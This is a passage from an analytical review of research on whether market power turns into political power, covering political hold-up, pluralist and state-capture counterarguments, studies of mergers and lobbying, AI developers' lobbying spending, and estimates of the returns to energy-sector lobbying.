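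Handing the decision to an expert agency would not be enough, because a simple majority could revoke the agency's mandate. Gratton and Lee recommend creating independent authorities by supermajority and appointing people who are strict with the industry.

Gratton and Lee also want antitrust authorities to watch industry standards. Suppose several companies sell the dirty service, and none is big enough to deter regulation on its own. One of them could switch to the clean version, wait for voters to ban the dirty one, and take over the market. An industry standard that allows only the dirty technology would prevent this. They call such an arrangement a "political cartel".

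A regulation that is hard to repeal is also hard to correct. The main model assumes that everyone knows in advance which technologies are possible and what harm they do, but with a new technology, voters might entrench a rule that turns out to be a mistake. Gratton and Lee warn that doing nothing is also risky, because voters who cannot restrain powerful companies by ordinary means may turn to populist leaders or demand nationalization.

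### What would count against the view

The claim that a company has power because governments anticipate how its users will react is hard to refute. If a government leaves the company alone, one can say that it feared the users, and if it regulates the company, one can say that the users must have changed their minds. To avoid this problem, researchers need to predict which companies will be powerful before they look at who won.

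Young (2016), in *The Structural Power of Business as a Causal Hypothesis*, proposes calling a company "structurally prominent" if it is important to the economy, and powerful only if there is evidence that its importance affected policy. If governments accommodate prominent companies no more than others, that counts against structural power. Interviews and internal records can also help show why officials did not regulate a company. If they never wanted to, or dropped a plan because it was badly designed, the company did not exercise power over them.

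Culpepper and Thelen acknowledge that platforms have often got what they wanted because the public wanted it too, so a lack of regulation may be a democratic outcome. Their theory predicts that platforms will suffer more regulatory defeats after losing users' trust, even if they keep their market share, and that they will do better with elected politicians than with courts. Evidence that trust made no difference, or that courts deferred to popular platforms as readily as parliaments do, would count against the theory.

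The best evidence of political hold-up would be company records showing that managers rejected a better design because it would have been easier to regulate. A harmful design is not enough, since the company may have chosen it because it was the cheapest. Apple, for example, warned that letting competing app stores onto iPhones would make them less secure. Gratton and Lee say it is difficult to know whether that is true, but that a company in Apple's position could benefit from designing its product so that competing stores would make it less secure. Their theory also implies that voters become more willing to regulate a harmful service when a rival that avoids the harm appears.

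It would count against the theory if voters banned a service that had no substitute and was worth more to them than the harm it did. But researchers would have to measure the perceived harm before the vote, because a scandal could change it. In the toy example, a scandal that raised the perceived harm from 4 to 7 would lead voters to ban the service even without a rival, because 6 − 7 is less than 0.

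## The view that firms are politically weaker than they look

Zingales's vicious circle and Gratton and Lee's political hold-up both assume that dominant firms often get their way. Skeptics question this with two different arguments. Pluralists say that dominant firms have little political power because other firms, organized groups and voters stop them. Other skeptics say that politicians capture dominant firms and use them for their own ends. In that case market power does create political power, but the state holds it instead of the firms.

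### Rivals, small firms and voters

The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank, made the pluralist argument about technology companies in February 2025. *The Tech Oligarchy That Isn’t* points out that both the first Trump administration and the Biden administration brought antitrust cases against these companies, which would be odd if the companies had captured their regulators. ITIF also doubts that the companies have much market power to convert. Android phones hold about 40 percent of the American market, 80 percent of retail sales still take place in physical stores, and the smartphone ended Microsoft's dominance of personal computing.

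ITIF has a stake in this conclusion. It lists Alphabet (Google's parent company), Amazon, Anthropic, Apple, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia among the supporters who gave it more than $10,000 in the past fiscal year. That doesn't make the argument wrong, but one of its comparisons is misleading. ITIF cites an estimate that big tech makes up just over 3 percent of the American economy, and compares this with John D. Rockefeller's fortune, which equaled 1.5 percent of GDP in 1937. The 3 percent is what the companies contribute in a year, while a fortune builds up over a lifetime. The companies would look far larger if measured by their stock market value.

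Manne and Stapp, writing for the International Center for Law & Economics, which Manne founded, argue that a company's size is a poor guide to its political activity. Partway through 2019, the retailer Costco, worth $130 billion, had spent $210,000 on lobbying that year, while the drug maker Amgen, worth $144 billion, had spent $8.54 million. These figures show that large companies differ widely in how much they lobby, but they are weak evidence about market power, which stock market value doesn't measure.

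Small firms can also win political fights. Almost every state legislative district has a car dealership, and its owner is often one of the richest and best-connected people there. Most states ban carmakers from selling directly to customers, which protects the dealers from much larger companies. The dealers won these laws state by state, without merging into national chains. The Supreme Court has held that antitrust law allows firms to lobby officials jointly, even if they hope to eliminate competition.

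Voters sometimes have more political influence than any company. The National Rifle Association spends less than $10 million on direct lobbying in a two-year election cycle, but it has 5.5 million members, and many of them vote in Republican primaries. Only 8.7 percent of registered voters voted in those primaries in 2018, so a motivated minority could decide them.

Concentrated industries may also need less from the government. Manne and Stapp quote a 1991 study by Grier, Munger and Roberts, who note that a few large firms can raise prices on their own, while a fragmented industry may need a law to do it for them. Grier and colleagues found that political activity rises with concentration until the four largest firms hold almost half the market, and then falls.

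Pluralism works best when some organized group opposes what a company wants. Carmakers fight dealers over who may sell cars, and cloud companies fight each other over government contracts. But rival firms have no reason to fight over a rule that helps every established firm in their industry, and Olson's theory suggests that the customers who pay for it will rarely organize.

### Why is there so little money in American politics?

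In 1972 the economist Gordon Tullock asked why interest groups spend so little on politics. American campaigns then cost about $200 million, while government spending and regulation involved hundreds of billions. If donations bought policy at that price, companies should have given far more.

Ansolabehere, de Figueiredo and Snyder (2003), in *Why is There so Little Money in U.S. Politics?*, found that companies still gave little compared with what they stood to gain from government. Defense companies and their employees gave $13.2 million to candidates and parties in 2000, when the government spent $134 billion on defense contracts. That is about one cent for every $100 in contracts.

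Stratmann estimated that the House would have voted 210 to 203 against the sugar subsidy in 1985 without the industry's campaign donations. Instead, the subsidy survived by 267 to 146. If the estimate is right, $192,000 in donations bought more than $5 billion in benefits over five years, or about $26,000 for every dollar. Ansolabehere and colleagues do not believe that donations generally bring such high returns, because other companies would have noticed and rushed to donate.

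In 2000, corporate, union and trade PACs gave far less than the law allowed, and 40 percent of Fortune 500 companies did not even have a PAC. A PAC could give a candidate up to $10,000 over two years, but the average contribution was $1,700, and only 4 percent of contributions came close to the limit. If all 2,300 active PACs had given the maximum to every member of Congress running for reelection, they would have given about $10 billion, 40 times what they actually gave.

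Ansolabehere and colleagues conclude that most political giving is closer to charity than to investment. Of the $3 billion that candidates and parties raised for the 2000 elections, about $2.4 billion came from individuals, who gave $115 on average. They could not expect a personal return and presumably gave because they cared about politics. Top executives at twelve large corporations gave 0.05 percent of their pay, close to the 0.04 percent of national income that the whole country spent on campaigns. Politicians who can raise enough from ordinary donors have little reason to change their votes for a company.

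This explanation was stronger in 2000, when PACs spent only about $20 million on independent campaigning. Independent political spending grew quickly after the 2010 court rulings and had passed $5 billion by the 2024 elections, according to Bombardini and Trebbi. A candidate who faces a hostile super PAC may find it harder to rely on small donations.

### A fuller count of political money

Bombardini and Trebbi's main reply is that campaign donations are only a small part of what companies use to influence politics. They counted five sources of influence for S&P 500 companies, and campaign money was usually the smallest. The largest was the value of employees' votes, followed by lobbying, political charity and connections to federal agencies. The median company's total was about $2.6 million a year, while the median chief executive earned $9.9 million. Bombardini and Trebbi think political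 spending deserves as much attention as executive pay, which few people would call too small to matter.

A narrow count of corporate political spending can miss a lot of money given through charity. Corporate foundations give more in districts whose representatives sit on committees that matter to the company, and they also fund nonprofits that comment on the same proposed federal rules as the company. Bombardini and Trebbi cite research in which a donation made a nonprofit 76 percent more likely to comment on a rule that the donor also commented on. In one case, a Louisiana homeless shelter that had received money from AT&T's foundation commented on AT&T's proposed merger with T-Mobile. Based on such research, Bombardini and Trebbi count 14.3 percent of foundation grants as political.

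However, the largest component is the estimated value of employees' votes, not money that anyone spent. Bombardini and Trebbi multiply a company's number of American employees by $145.60, an estimate of what one vote is worth to a politician. A company with 100,000 American workers therefore gets a score of $14.56 million even if it never mentions politics to them. A large retailer scores far higher by this method than an internet company with few employees and a hundred million users. Bombardini and Trebbi also value connections by the government contracts they seem to bring in, so this part of the total measures the results of influence instead of its cost.

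The fuller count reduces Tullock's puzzle but doesn't solve it. For the 716 companies in the sample, an average of $7 million each comes to about $5 billion a year, while the government spends trillions. The count also leaves out threats that companies never had to carry out.

### How politicians could capture firms

Ansolabehere and colleagues also mention models in which legislators hold most of the bargaining power. A committee chair can threaten an industry with regulation or harassing oversight unless it contributes, and can collect large sums without changing policy much.

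Suppose a company would earn 100 if officials left it alone. An official threatens an investigation that would cost it 30, so the company donates 10 to avert it and is left with 90. Another company, which would also earn 100, donates 10 for a favor worth 30 and ends up with 120. Public records would show the same donation in both cases, although the first company is paying for protection and the second is buying influence.

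In their 2024 conference abstract *Competition and Political Power*, Ducci and Miller argue that an asymmetry between firms and governments makes it easier for politicians to capture large firms. Their different powers could produce such an asymmetry. A government can sue a company, block its mergers, cancel its contracts and prosecute its managers, while a company can lobby, donate or move its investment elsewhere but can't imprison officials.

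Size can make the asymmetry worse. A large company often has more contracts, permits and pending mergers to lose, and it is easier to supervise. If most people get their news through four companies, a president who wants more favorable coverage can pressure four chief executives. If they get it from 3,000 independent websites, the president would have to threaten thousands of owners. Many would have no federal business to lose, and a few refusals would be enough to keep critical coverage available.

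But a government that depends on a company can't punish it without hurting itself. If a firm is the only supplier of something the military needs, a threat to cancel its contract may not be credible. Concentration can therefore strengthen either side, depending on which could more easily do without the other.

Politicians may even prefer concentrated markets. Pond and Lee (2025), in *Antitrust and corporate taxation*, note that firms that face less competition earn larger profits, which governments can tax and firms can use to reward friendly politicians. Pond and Lee expect governments to be more lenient in competition policy toward firms that bring in more revenue.

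Ducci and Miller warn that antitrust regulators who try to fight the problem of companies' political power may make it worse. One possible reason is that a politician who influences the antitrust agency can demand obedience from companies by threatening to break them up. Manne and Stapp cite a related objection, that stricter enforcement gives companies another reason to lobby for leniency.

### German industry under the Nazis

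Some advocates of stronger antitrust enforcement argue that monopolies and cartels brought Hitler to power. In *Fascism and Monopoly* (2020), the legal scholar Daniel Crane tests this claim against business histories and the records of the American occupation office that dealt with German cartels after the war. He concludes that big business mostly did not support Hitler before he became chancellor in 1933, but that extreme concentration helped Hitler seize and consolidate total power.

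German courts had accepted cartels since the 1890s, and mergers faced few obstacles. The leading chemical companies formed two cartels in 1904 and merged into a single firm, IG Farben, in 1925. In the 1930s IG Farben produced all of Germany's synthetic rubber and lubricating oil, 90 percent of its plastics and 64 percent of its explosives.

Crane describes a "Faustian bargain" in which firms supported the Nazi regime from 1933 onward and received monopoly profits in return. In June 1933 the regime made participation in cartels mandatory, which turned the cartels into a means of controlling industry. It also relied on the companies' administrative staff, and the U.S. War Department believed the Nazis would have been "helpless" without them.

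Crane (2020) recounts in *Democracy and Monopoly in Governments, Markets, and Firms* that power also became more concentrated inside the companies. In 1937–1938, IG Farben absorbed its 46 largely autonomous subsidiaries and moved most of its central committee's powers to the company's president. Even board members lost access to financial reports. Alfried Krupp asked Hitler to place his family's arms company under a single head, and a 1943 decree gave the family complete control. Crane suspects that concentration in markets, governments and firms is mutually reinforcing, but says he is "very far" from a strong empirical claim.

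The Krupp decree shows that a firm can benefit from being captured by the state. IG Farben also profited, taking over industries in conquered countries and taking part in the crimes at Auschwitz. The companies were accomplices, and the state's greater power does not excuse them.

It is harder to show that Hitler needed the concentration that already existed. The economist Tyler Cowen, quoted by the Niskanen Center, another Washington think tank, objects that a well-known history of IG Farben shows how the company profited from the war, not how concentration brings totalitarian regimes to power. This objection only partly applies to Crane's mechanisms, because they concern what happened after Hitler took office. But a regime that could force firms into cartels within months might also have controlled a more competitive industry, and we can't tell from a single country whether it would have.

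Crane also doubts that his findings call for much stricter antitrust enforcement, because current law would already forbid most of the conduct that created Germany's monopolies. In 2020 he was both a professor and counsel at Paul, Weiss, a large corporate law firm.

Data from many countries might help, but the direction of influence can be unclear. A ProMarket article covering 80 countries from 1990 to 2019 attributes roughly a quarter of the recent global decline in democracy to weaker competition. Such a link could arise because firms captured politicians or because politicians captured firms.

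### Telling weakness from capture

ITIF describes the technology executives at Trump's 2025 inauguration as "supplicants", which it takes as proof that the industry does not control the government. But if executives feel they have to please a president, the president may be able to use their companies, and ITIF's argument does not rule that out.

A $10 billion Defense Department cloud contract is similarly ambiguous. Microsoft won it over Amazon in 2019, and Manne and Stapp mention it as an example of large companies with conflicting interests. Amazon sued, claiming that Trump had improperly influenced the bidding. Trump regarded *The Washington Post*, which Amazon's founder Jeff Bezos owns, as a political enemy. If Amazon was right, the president used a contract to punish a newspaper's owner.

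The arguments make different predictions. If the pluralists are right, a dominant company should often lose when other organized groups oppose it, and should not win more often as its market share grows. Administrations of both parties should keep suing it regardless of what its executives say or whom they support. Breaking it up should make little political difference.

If politicians capture firms, firms should change their political behavior when a new government takes office, even if their customers and the law stay the same. Those with large contracts, pending mergers or open lawsuits should change the most, and smaller competitors with little federal business the least. Some firms would probably also accept policies that reduce their profits. Breaking up a dominant firm should then make the industry harder for a government to control, unless officials can use the breakup itself as a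 threat.

Both arguments are compatible with frequent investigations of large companies, so how the investigations end is more informative. A court ruling or a settlement that addresses the alleged misconduct fits the pluralist view. If officials drop a case after the company makes an unrelated concession, such as changing its news coverage, that suggests capture. A change in a company's behavior after an election is weaker evidence, because the company may be responding to the same shift in public opinion that brought the new government to power. Comparing the company with similar firms that have no business before the government would help distinguish political pressure from a response to public opinion.

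## Does market concentration raise political spending?

If market power leads to political power, companies should spend more on politics as their markets become more concentrated. Two studies tested this with the same American database of lobbying reports for 1999 to 2017, and their results seem to conflict. Cowgill and colleagues found that companies lobby more after they merge. McCarty and Shahshahani found that concentrated sectors don't spend a larger share of their revenue on lobbying than other sectors.

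### Lobbying before and after mergers

A merger can appear to increase lobbying simply because it combines two companies' spending. If a company that spends $300,000 on lobbying every half-year buys one that spends $200,000, the buyer's reported spending will rise by 67 percent to $500,000, even if total lobbying stays the same. Cowgill and colleagues avoided this problem by treating companies that would eventually merge as one unit from the beginning. In the example, the unit spends $500,000 both before and after the merger. They grouped about 15,000 companies, most of them listed on a stock exchange, into about 12,000 units. They also held each unit's total revenue constant so that ordinary growth would not look like an effect of the merger.

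Units that merged spent an average of $334,000 per half-year on lobbying, compared with $21,000 for companies that never merged. Comparing the two groups directly would mostly show that big companies merge more and lobby more. One of the study's methods, called an event study, therefore follows each unit over time and compares the change in its lobbying after a merger with the change at companies not merging in the same period. A stricter version also accounts for trends in each industry and for companies that always spend more in certain election years. Lobbying rose by about $69,000 to $74,000 per half-year after the average merger.

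But companies do not merge at random. A company that expects a new regulation might both merge and hire lobbyists because of it. The other method tries to avoid this problem by using the fact that mergers come in waves. Cowgill and colleagues give each unit a score that predicts its mergers from the industries it started in and the number of mergers in those industries since. If a unit began with 80 percent of its revenue in telecommunications and 20 percent in retail, and there have since been ten mergers in telecommunications and five in retail, its score is 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 5 = 9. They then estimate how lobbying changes with the part of each unit's merger activity that this score predicts. By this method, a merger raises lobbying by $142,000 to $179,000 per half-year. This estimate is probably higher than the first method's because the companies that follow merger waves tend to be large.

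The wave method works only if merger waves affect lobbying solely through mergers. That is doubtful, because new regulations and technologies are known to cause merger waves and can also give companies a reason to lobby even if they don't merge. Cowgill and colleagues partly address this with a version of the event study that compares companies only with others in the same industry and half-year. It gave similar results, so industry-wide shocks probably don't explain the whole increase.

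The estimated overall increase is $70,000 to $180,000 per half-year, or about 15 to 35 percent of merging companies' average spending. The effect on campaign donations is much weaker. Donations from company PACs rose by $4,000 to $10,000 per half-year, and in some versions of the analysis the rise could be due to chance.

Mergers also lead some companies to start lobbying, as the model by Cowgill and colleagues predicts. In their summary, a merger raises the probability that a company sets up its first in-house lobbying team by 1.5 to 2.1 percentage points, although the wave method gives about 7 points. Even the lower figure is considerable, since only 8 percent of companies lobbied at the beginning of the period. The evidence that mergers lead companies to hire their first outside lobbyists is weaker. This fits the idea that a fixed cost keeps many companies out of politics, because an outside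 lobbyist costs less than a new department. Once a company has an in-house team, it lobbies in 87 percent of the following half-years, so a merger can have a lasting effect on its political activity.

Two other explanations seem unlikely. One is that companies lobby to get the merger approved, but there is little sign that lobbying rises in the six months before mergers, even those large enough that companies had to notify the antitrust authorities. One reason may be that approval was rarely in doubt. In the 2010s, the authorities asked for more information about fewer than 4 percent of reported mergers each year. The other explanation is that a merged company lobbies more because politicians start to attack it. Cowgill and colleagues found no more discussion of political risk in companies' calls with investors after mergers, but only about a third of the sample held such calls regularly.

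### Is market power the reason?

A merger can reduce competition only if the companies were competing. So if market power drives the increase in lobbying, mergers within an industry should have a larger effect than mergers across industries, and they do. The estimates imply that lobbying spending rises by about $83,000 per half-year if all the merging companies started in the same industry, and by about $50,000 if they came from five different ones. The effect is also larger for companies with above-average revenue, as the theory predicts.

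The $50,000 is harder to attribute to market power. A merged company might hire a full-time lobbyist simply because it has enough political business to keep one busy, whatever it sells. Market power may account for only part of the increase. The study has no data on prices or on how easily customers could switch, so it can't be used to estimate how large that part is.

Trade associations also spend more on lobbying after mergers, about $154,000 to $209,000 more per half-year for each merger in their industry. Merged companies therefore do not seem to replace their associations' lobbying with their own. The trade association result is less certain because it is based on about 60 industries rather than thousands of companies.

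Equitable Growth's *New research suggests connections between market concentration and the exercise of political power in the United States*, a commentary from a Washington think tank, cautions that much lobbying expenditure goes unreported. This could bias the results if mergers cause more of it to be reported. Before 2008, for example, lobbying reports did not have to give a specific amount below $10,000. Two companies that each spent $9,000 would have appeared to spend almost nothing, but after a merger their $18,000 would have appeared in full. This effect is too small to explain a rise of $70,000, but lobbying by people who never register could bias the results more.

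An extra $140,000 a year in lobbying per merger is little money for a large company, but the sample included roughly 3,000 mergers. If each had the average effect, together they would have added about $420 million a year to lobbying by 2017. All for-profit businesses spent $2.31 billion on lobbying that year.

### Nearly a million lobbying reports

McCarty and Shahshahani spent years cleaning 972,005 reports. The tobacco company R.J. Reynolds, for instance, appeared under 23 names. The cleaned data cover 42,066 companies, associations and other participants, which spent $60.4 billion from 1999 to 2017.

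McCarty and Shahshahani mainly measure concentration with the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index (HHI), the sum of all participants' squared market shares. A monopoly has an HHI of 100² = 10,000, and two equal firms have 50² + 50² = 5,000. For federal lobbying as a whole, the HHI is only 16. The four biggest spenders account for 4 percent of the total, even though one of them, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, spent almost $1 billion. McCarty and Shahshahani see this as a sign of political pluralism. Yet the top 1 percent of participants did 54 percent of the spending, and an HHI for all lobbying is a poor guide to concentration in the lobbying over any particular law. A hospital association and an arms manufacturer rarely oppose each other, so adding a thousand hospitals to the data would lower the HHI without weakening the manufacturer.

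They also compared the 100 companies with the highest revenue with the 100 organizations, excluding associations, that spent the most on lobbying. On average, 39 companies were on both lists, with little change over time. That is well above the handful expected if size were unrelated to lobbying, but well below the 100 expected if size determined it. The comparison measures size rather than market power, since a company can dominate a small market without being among the 100 largest.

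McCarty and Shahshahani tested Olson's theory most directly, by comparing sectors. In six versions of the analysis, they found no link between a sector's concentration and the share of its revenue that it spends on lobbying. They also did not find that lobbying is more concentrated in sectors where sales are more concentrated. In some versions, the relationship was negative.

These tests have serious limitations. There are only 20 sectors, and each is very broad. The "Information" sector includes software companies, telephone networks and newspapers, which mostly do not compete with one another. Eight of the 20, including manufacturing, retail and transportation, are missing from the tests for lack of data. These eight account for about 40 percent of the lobbying that McCarty and Shahshahani could assign to a sector. The government also measures concentration only once every five years, so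 they had to use the same figure for several years in a row, which they acknowledge is "far from ideal".

Their estimates are too imprecise to support their claim that the link between concentration and the share of revenue spent on lobbying is a "precise zero". The average sector spends about 0.02 percent of its revenue on lobbying. Even the most precise of their six estimates is compatible with lobbying rising by 0.01 percent of revenue for every 100-point rise in HHI, which would increase the average sector's lobbying by half. The sector tests therefore don't support the theory, but they don't rule out a substantial effect.

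Changes over time are no more conclusive. Lobbying more than doubled between 1999 and 2009 and then leveled off, and average concentration followed a similar path. But markups, the gap between prices and costs, were stable while lobbying grew, then rose after lobbying leveled off. Whether lobbying seems to follow market power depends on how one measures it.

### How lobbying changes as a company grows

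McCarty and Shahshahani also studied individual companies. They estimated that a company with 1 percent more revenue than another in its sector spends 0.49 percent more on lobbying, and that when a company's own revenue grows by 1 percent, its lobbying spending grows by 0.70 percent. Bigger companies thus spend more on lobbying, but a smaller share of their revenue. This may be because each additional study a company gives officials influences them less.

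The elasticity was almost the same for the four largest companies in each sector as for the rest. McCarty and Shahshahani conclude that concentration affects lobbying only because it involves larger companies. But this comparison is a weak test of whether market power matters, because being among the four largest companies in a sector as broad as finance and insurance mainly reflects size. Such a company may have dozens of competitors in everything it sells, while a much smaller one may have none.

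### How both studies can be right

The results are less contradictory than they seem, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose a company with $1 billion in revenue spends $1 million on lobbying, and the elasticity of lobbying spending with respect to revenue is 0.5, so a company with four times the revenue spends twice as much.

| Situation | Revenue | Lobbying | Largest company's share of sales | Largest company's share of lobbying | Lobbying as a share of revenue |
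|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two equal companies | $1 billion each | $1 million each | 50% | 50% | 0.10% |
| One of them grows | $4 billion and $1 billion | $2 million and $1 million | 80% | 67% | 0.06% |
| The equal companies merge, and only size matters | $2 billion | $1.41 million | 100% | 100% | 0.07% |
| The equal companies merge and lobby 25% more than before | $2 billion | $2.5 million | 100% | 100% | 0.125% |

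When one company grows, the industry becomes much more concentrated and total lobbying rises from $2 million to $3 million. But lobbying falls as a share of revenue, and it is less concentrated than sales. Total dollars are the relevant measure for concerns about how many lobbyists a dominant company can afford, but McCarty and Shahshahani use lobbying as a share of revenue to test Olson's theory.

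The example also shows that a merger must affect lobbying differently from ordinary growth. If only size mattered, two equal companies would cut their combined lobbying by 29 percent after merging, since one large company spends less than two small ones with the same total revenue. With an elasticity of 0.7, they would still cut it by 19 percent. But Cowgill and colleagues found that lobbying rose by 15 to 35 percent. Given McCarty and Shahshahani's low elasticities, this increase implies that something other than size pushed lobbying up. Reduced competition is a plausible cause, at least when the merging companies were in the same industry.

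If mergers raise lobbying without raising revenue, sectors with many mergers should gradually spend a larger share of their revenue on lobbying, but McCarty and Shahshahani found no sign of this. The sector data may be too coarse to show the effect. Finance and insurance companies spent an average of $341 million a year on lobbying, so it would take about 24 average mergers to raise the sector's spending by 1 percent. The sector tests also remove any change common to all sectors, including the effect of an economy-wide merger wave.

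The merger study follows the same companies and does not have to define sectors, so it is better evidence on whether increased concentration makes companies lobby more. The sector study is better evidence against the broader claim that a few dominant companies have taken over lobbying. Small and medium-sized companies still lobby a great deal, and most of the differences in lobbying between industries have causes other than concentration, such as how heavily the government regulates them.

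### Lobbying alone or through an association

Concentration may also change who does the lobbying. *Competition and Political Organization* (2012), a study of trade policy by Bombardini and Trebbi, found that companies in concentrated industries tend to lobby on their own, while those in competitive industries rely more on trade associations. This could explain why lobbying sometimes looks more concentrated in competitive sectors, because 500 small companies that lobby through one association appear in lobbying reports as a single large participant.

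McCarty and Shahshahani reject this explanation for their own results, saying that associations' share of lobbying hardly varies with a sector's concentration. But the table they cite gives estimates for sector revenue, not concentration, perhaps because of a misprint, so readers cannot check the claim.

A dominant company has an advantage when it lobbies by itself, because it doesn't have to compromise with other companies. A trade association can lobby only for things its members agree on. It might ask for a tariff that helps all of them, but not for a contract that only one can win.

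### Evidence from other countries

A test abroad did not support Olson's theory either. Barber, Pierskalla and Weschle studied a sample of countries, many with low and middle incomes, and found no effect of industry concentration on whether firms lobby or join a business association. The result held when they compared only firms within the same country. But lobbying may mean something different in countries where companies get favors mainly through personal contacts, so a survey question about it could miss much of their influence.

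In *Connecting to Power* (2023), Akcigit, Baslandze and Lotti studied one kind of personal contact, companies' employment of local politicians, by linking records on Italian companies, workers and politicians from 1993 to 2014. Market leaders were much more likely than their competitors to employ a politician, and much less likely to innovate. American lobbying reports would not show these jobs, because they involve a salary and no registered lobbyist. But companies that employed politicians also grew faster, so some may have become market leaders because of their connections.

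The most ambitious claim is that weaker competition accounts for roughly a quarter of the recent global decline in democracy. This estimate comes from *(Market) power is (political) power! The pressure of declining competition on democracy* (Basihos, 2025), a study of 80 countries. Basihos estimated markups from the accounts of more than 57,000 listed companies and compared them with an index of how free and fair each country's elections and politics are. Democracy declined more where markups rose. In an article for ProMarket, Basihos attributes nearly 42 percent of the democratic decline in the United States since 1995 to market power.

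To show that market power causes changes in democracy, Basihos uses unexpected events at very large companies, such as a successful new product or a supply problem. If the markup of a company with 20 percent of a country's sales rises by 10 points, the country's average markup rises by 2 points. Basihos argues that because such events have nothing to do with politics, any later change in democracy must be an effect of market power.

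This requires two assumptions, and both are questionable. The first is that the events are unrelated to politics. But a company's markup can also jump because the government has given it a license or shut out its foreign competitors, and governments that are becoming less democratic may be especially likely to do this for their allies. In that case, the decline of democracy would be causing the rise in market power. The second is that the events affect democracy only through market power. But when a country's largest company does unusually well, it also pays more taxes and hires more people, which could help an authoritarian government stay popular. Basihos points out that markups began to rise before democracy declined, but many other changes in the 1990s, such as the spread of the internet, also began before the decline.

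Basihos also found that nearly all of the effect came from the largest 5 percent of companies, and that a general rise in markups had no noticeable effect. In American data, companies with higher markups lobbied more, mainly because they were larger. McCarty and Shahshahani similarly conclude that revenue drives lobbying, but Basihos argues that market power is still a cause if it helps companies grow and growth leads them to lobby more. Both American studies hold revenue constant in their main analyses, which leaves out this part of the effect, so they may underestimate the total effect of market power.

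### Technology and AI companies

The large technology companies began lobbying at very different times, and their spending does not closely follow their market power. McCarty and Shahshahani tracked lobbying by six of them. Microsoft spent $6.6 million in 1999, when the Justice Department was suing it for monopolization. Google did not lobby the federal government before 2003 and first spent more than $1 million in 2007, when it was already the leading search engine. Its spending jumped in 2011 and 2012, while the Federal Trade Commission was investigating it, and reached $22.5 million in 2017. Facebook started lobbying in 2009 and was among the three biggest spenders of the six for most of 2012 to 2017.

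Google's history suggests that a dominant company may lobby little until the government threatens it. But Microsoft's spending peaked in 2013, long after its antitrust case. Apple hardly fits any simple theory, since it has often had the highest revenue of the six companies since 2010, yet from 2012 onward only Twitter spent less on lobbying. Amazon's federal spending rose sharply from 2015, and McCarty and Shahshahani suspect that the company also lobbied heavily in the states, where legislators decide on sales taxes.

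The merger study provides little evidence about these companies because it only covers mergers between companies that publish their accounts, and technology companies often buy start-ups that don't. It would exclude Facebook's 2012 purchase of Instagram, for example, which critics regard as one of the most important acquisitions in social media.

Lobbying by the younger AI developers has grown from a low base. OpenAI reported $260,000 in federal lobbying for 2023 and $1.76 million for 2024, while Anthropic went from $280,000 to $720,000. Sales growth can't explain OpenAI's increase. If lobbying has a revenue elasticity of 0.7, OpenAI's revenue would have had to grow about fifteenfold in a year, which it did not. The company also hadn't merged with a competitor. It is more likely that it was building a policy department as Congress began to take an interest in AI. These increases are therefore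 poor evidence that market power in AI leads to political spending.

Lobbying reports also leave out much of the political money in AI. Leading the Future's campaign against Alex Bores, for example, cost over four times as much as OpenAI spent on federal lobbying in 2024. Investors and executives paid for the campaign, so it would not appear in OpenAI's reports even if it served the company's interests.

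### What a decisive study would need

The best test would compare mergers that narrowly won approval with mergers that the authorities or courts narrowly blocked. Companies in both groups wanted to merge and presumably had similar reasons, so a later difference in lobbying would probably be an effect of the merger. Any one country may have too few blocked mergers for this comparison, and companies whose mergers were blocked might lobby more out of resentment or to change the law.

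Researchers would also need to measure market power directly, for example by how many customers leave when a company raises its price, and find out what companies lobby for. Lobbying reports usually omit the company's position, so a company that wants to keep competitors out can look the same as one that wants to let them in. For this reason, Cowgill and colleagues recommend studying single industries, and point to recent work by Moshary and Slattery on mergers and lobbying among car dealers.

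Breakups offer a test in the opposite direction. The method of treating several companies as one unit works equally well when a company splits.

For AI, researchers could compare political spending by developers that face the same bill but have different market shares, counting donations from executives and investors as well as the companies' own lobbying. If the developer with the fewest competitors consistently spends more than its size would predict, that would support the theory that market concentration raises political spending. If spending rises at all of the developers whenever a bill comes up, the threat of regulation is a better explanation.

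## Does political spending buy laws and elections?

A company that uses its leverage to lobby more after a merger may get little in return. Studies of American legislation suggest that lobbying rarely decides whether a policy becomes law but can still be very profitable for the companies that pay for it. The evidence that spending buys elections is weaker, and the win rates that industries advertise can make it look stronger than it is.

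### Lobbying on energy policy

A policy can become law even if the bill that first contained it fails, so counting how many lobbied bills pass is a poor way to measure the effect of lobbying. In 2008, an energy bill with a tax credit for solar power failed, but Congress then put the credit into its bailout of the financial industry. Kang (2015), in *Policy Influence and Private Returns from Lobbying in the Energy Sector*, therefore tracked individual policies from bill to bill. She found 538 energy policies that came before Congress in 2007 and 2008, 45 of which became law.

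Kang grouped the biggest energy lobbies into four coalitions: coal, oil and gas, nuclear, and renewables. Lobbying reports give a company's total spending but not what it spent on each policy. She estimated those amounts with a model in which each coalition spends more on a policy until another dollar would no longer pay for itself. She chose the version of the model that best fit the coalitions' total spending, the policies they lobbied on and the policies that passed.

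By this estimate, lobbying changed a policy's chance of becoming law by an average of only 0.054 percentage points. Coalitions lobbied on 460 of the policies, so all this lobbying would have changed the outcome of about a quarter of one policy. Even at the top of Kang's margin of error, it would have changed the outcome of about two.

Lobbying seems to work better against a policy than for it. Kang calculated the most that a coalition could achieve if nobody else lobbied:

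| Spending on one policy | Increase in the chance of a policy that would otherwise certainly fail | Decrease in the chance of a policy that would otherwise certainly pass |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | 0.005 points | 0.12 points |
| $66,000 | 0.017 points | 0.40 points |
| $3 million | 0.050 points | 1.19 points |

This makes sense because a proposal must get through committees, both chambers and the president, while its opponents need to block it only once. But the difference disappears in another version of Kang's model, and her estimate for $3 million of opposition is so imprecise that the true effect could be zero.

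### How a tiny effect can pay

The coal coalition spent about $292,000 on each policy it lobbied on, and Kang estimates that the average policy was worth $802 million to it. She estimates an average return of 146 percent, which means the coalition recovered its spending and gained another $425,000, for a total of $717,000. Lobbying would produce that return by changing the chance that an $802 million policy is enacted by only about 0.09 percentage points. This figure is approximate because Kang calculated the return for each policy before averaging.

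In Kang's model, spending ten times as much only about doubles the effect. The first dollars earn much more than the last ones, so the average return can be high even when another dollar would bring in nothing extra. This may explain why the coalition doesn't spend far more despite such high returns, and it may explain part of Tullock's puzzle about why there is so little money in politics.

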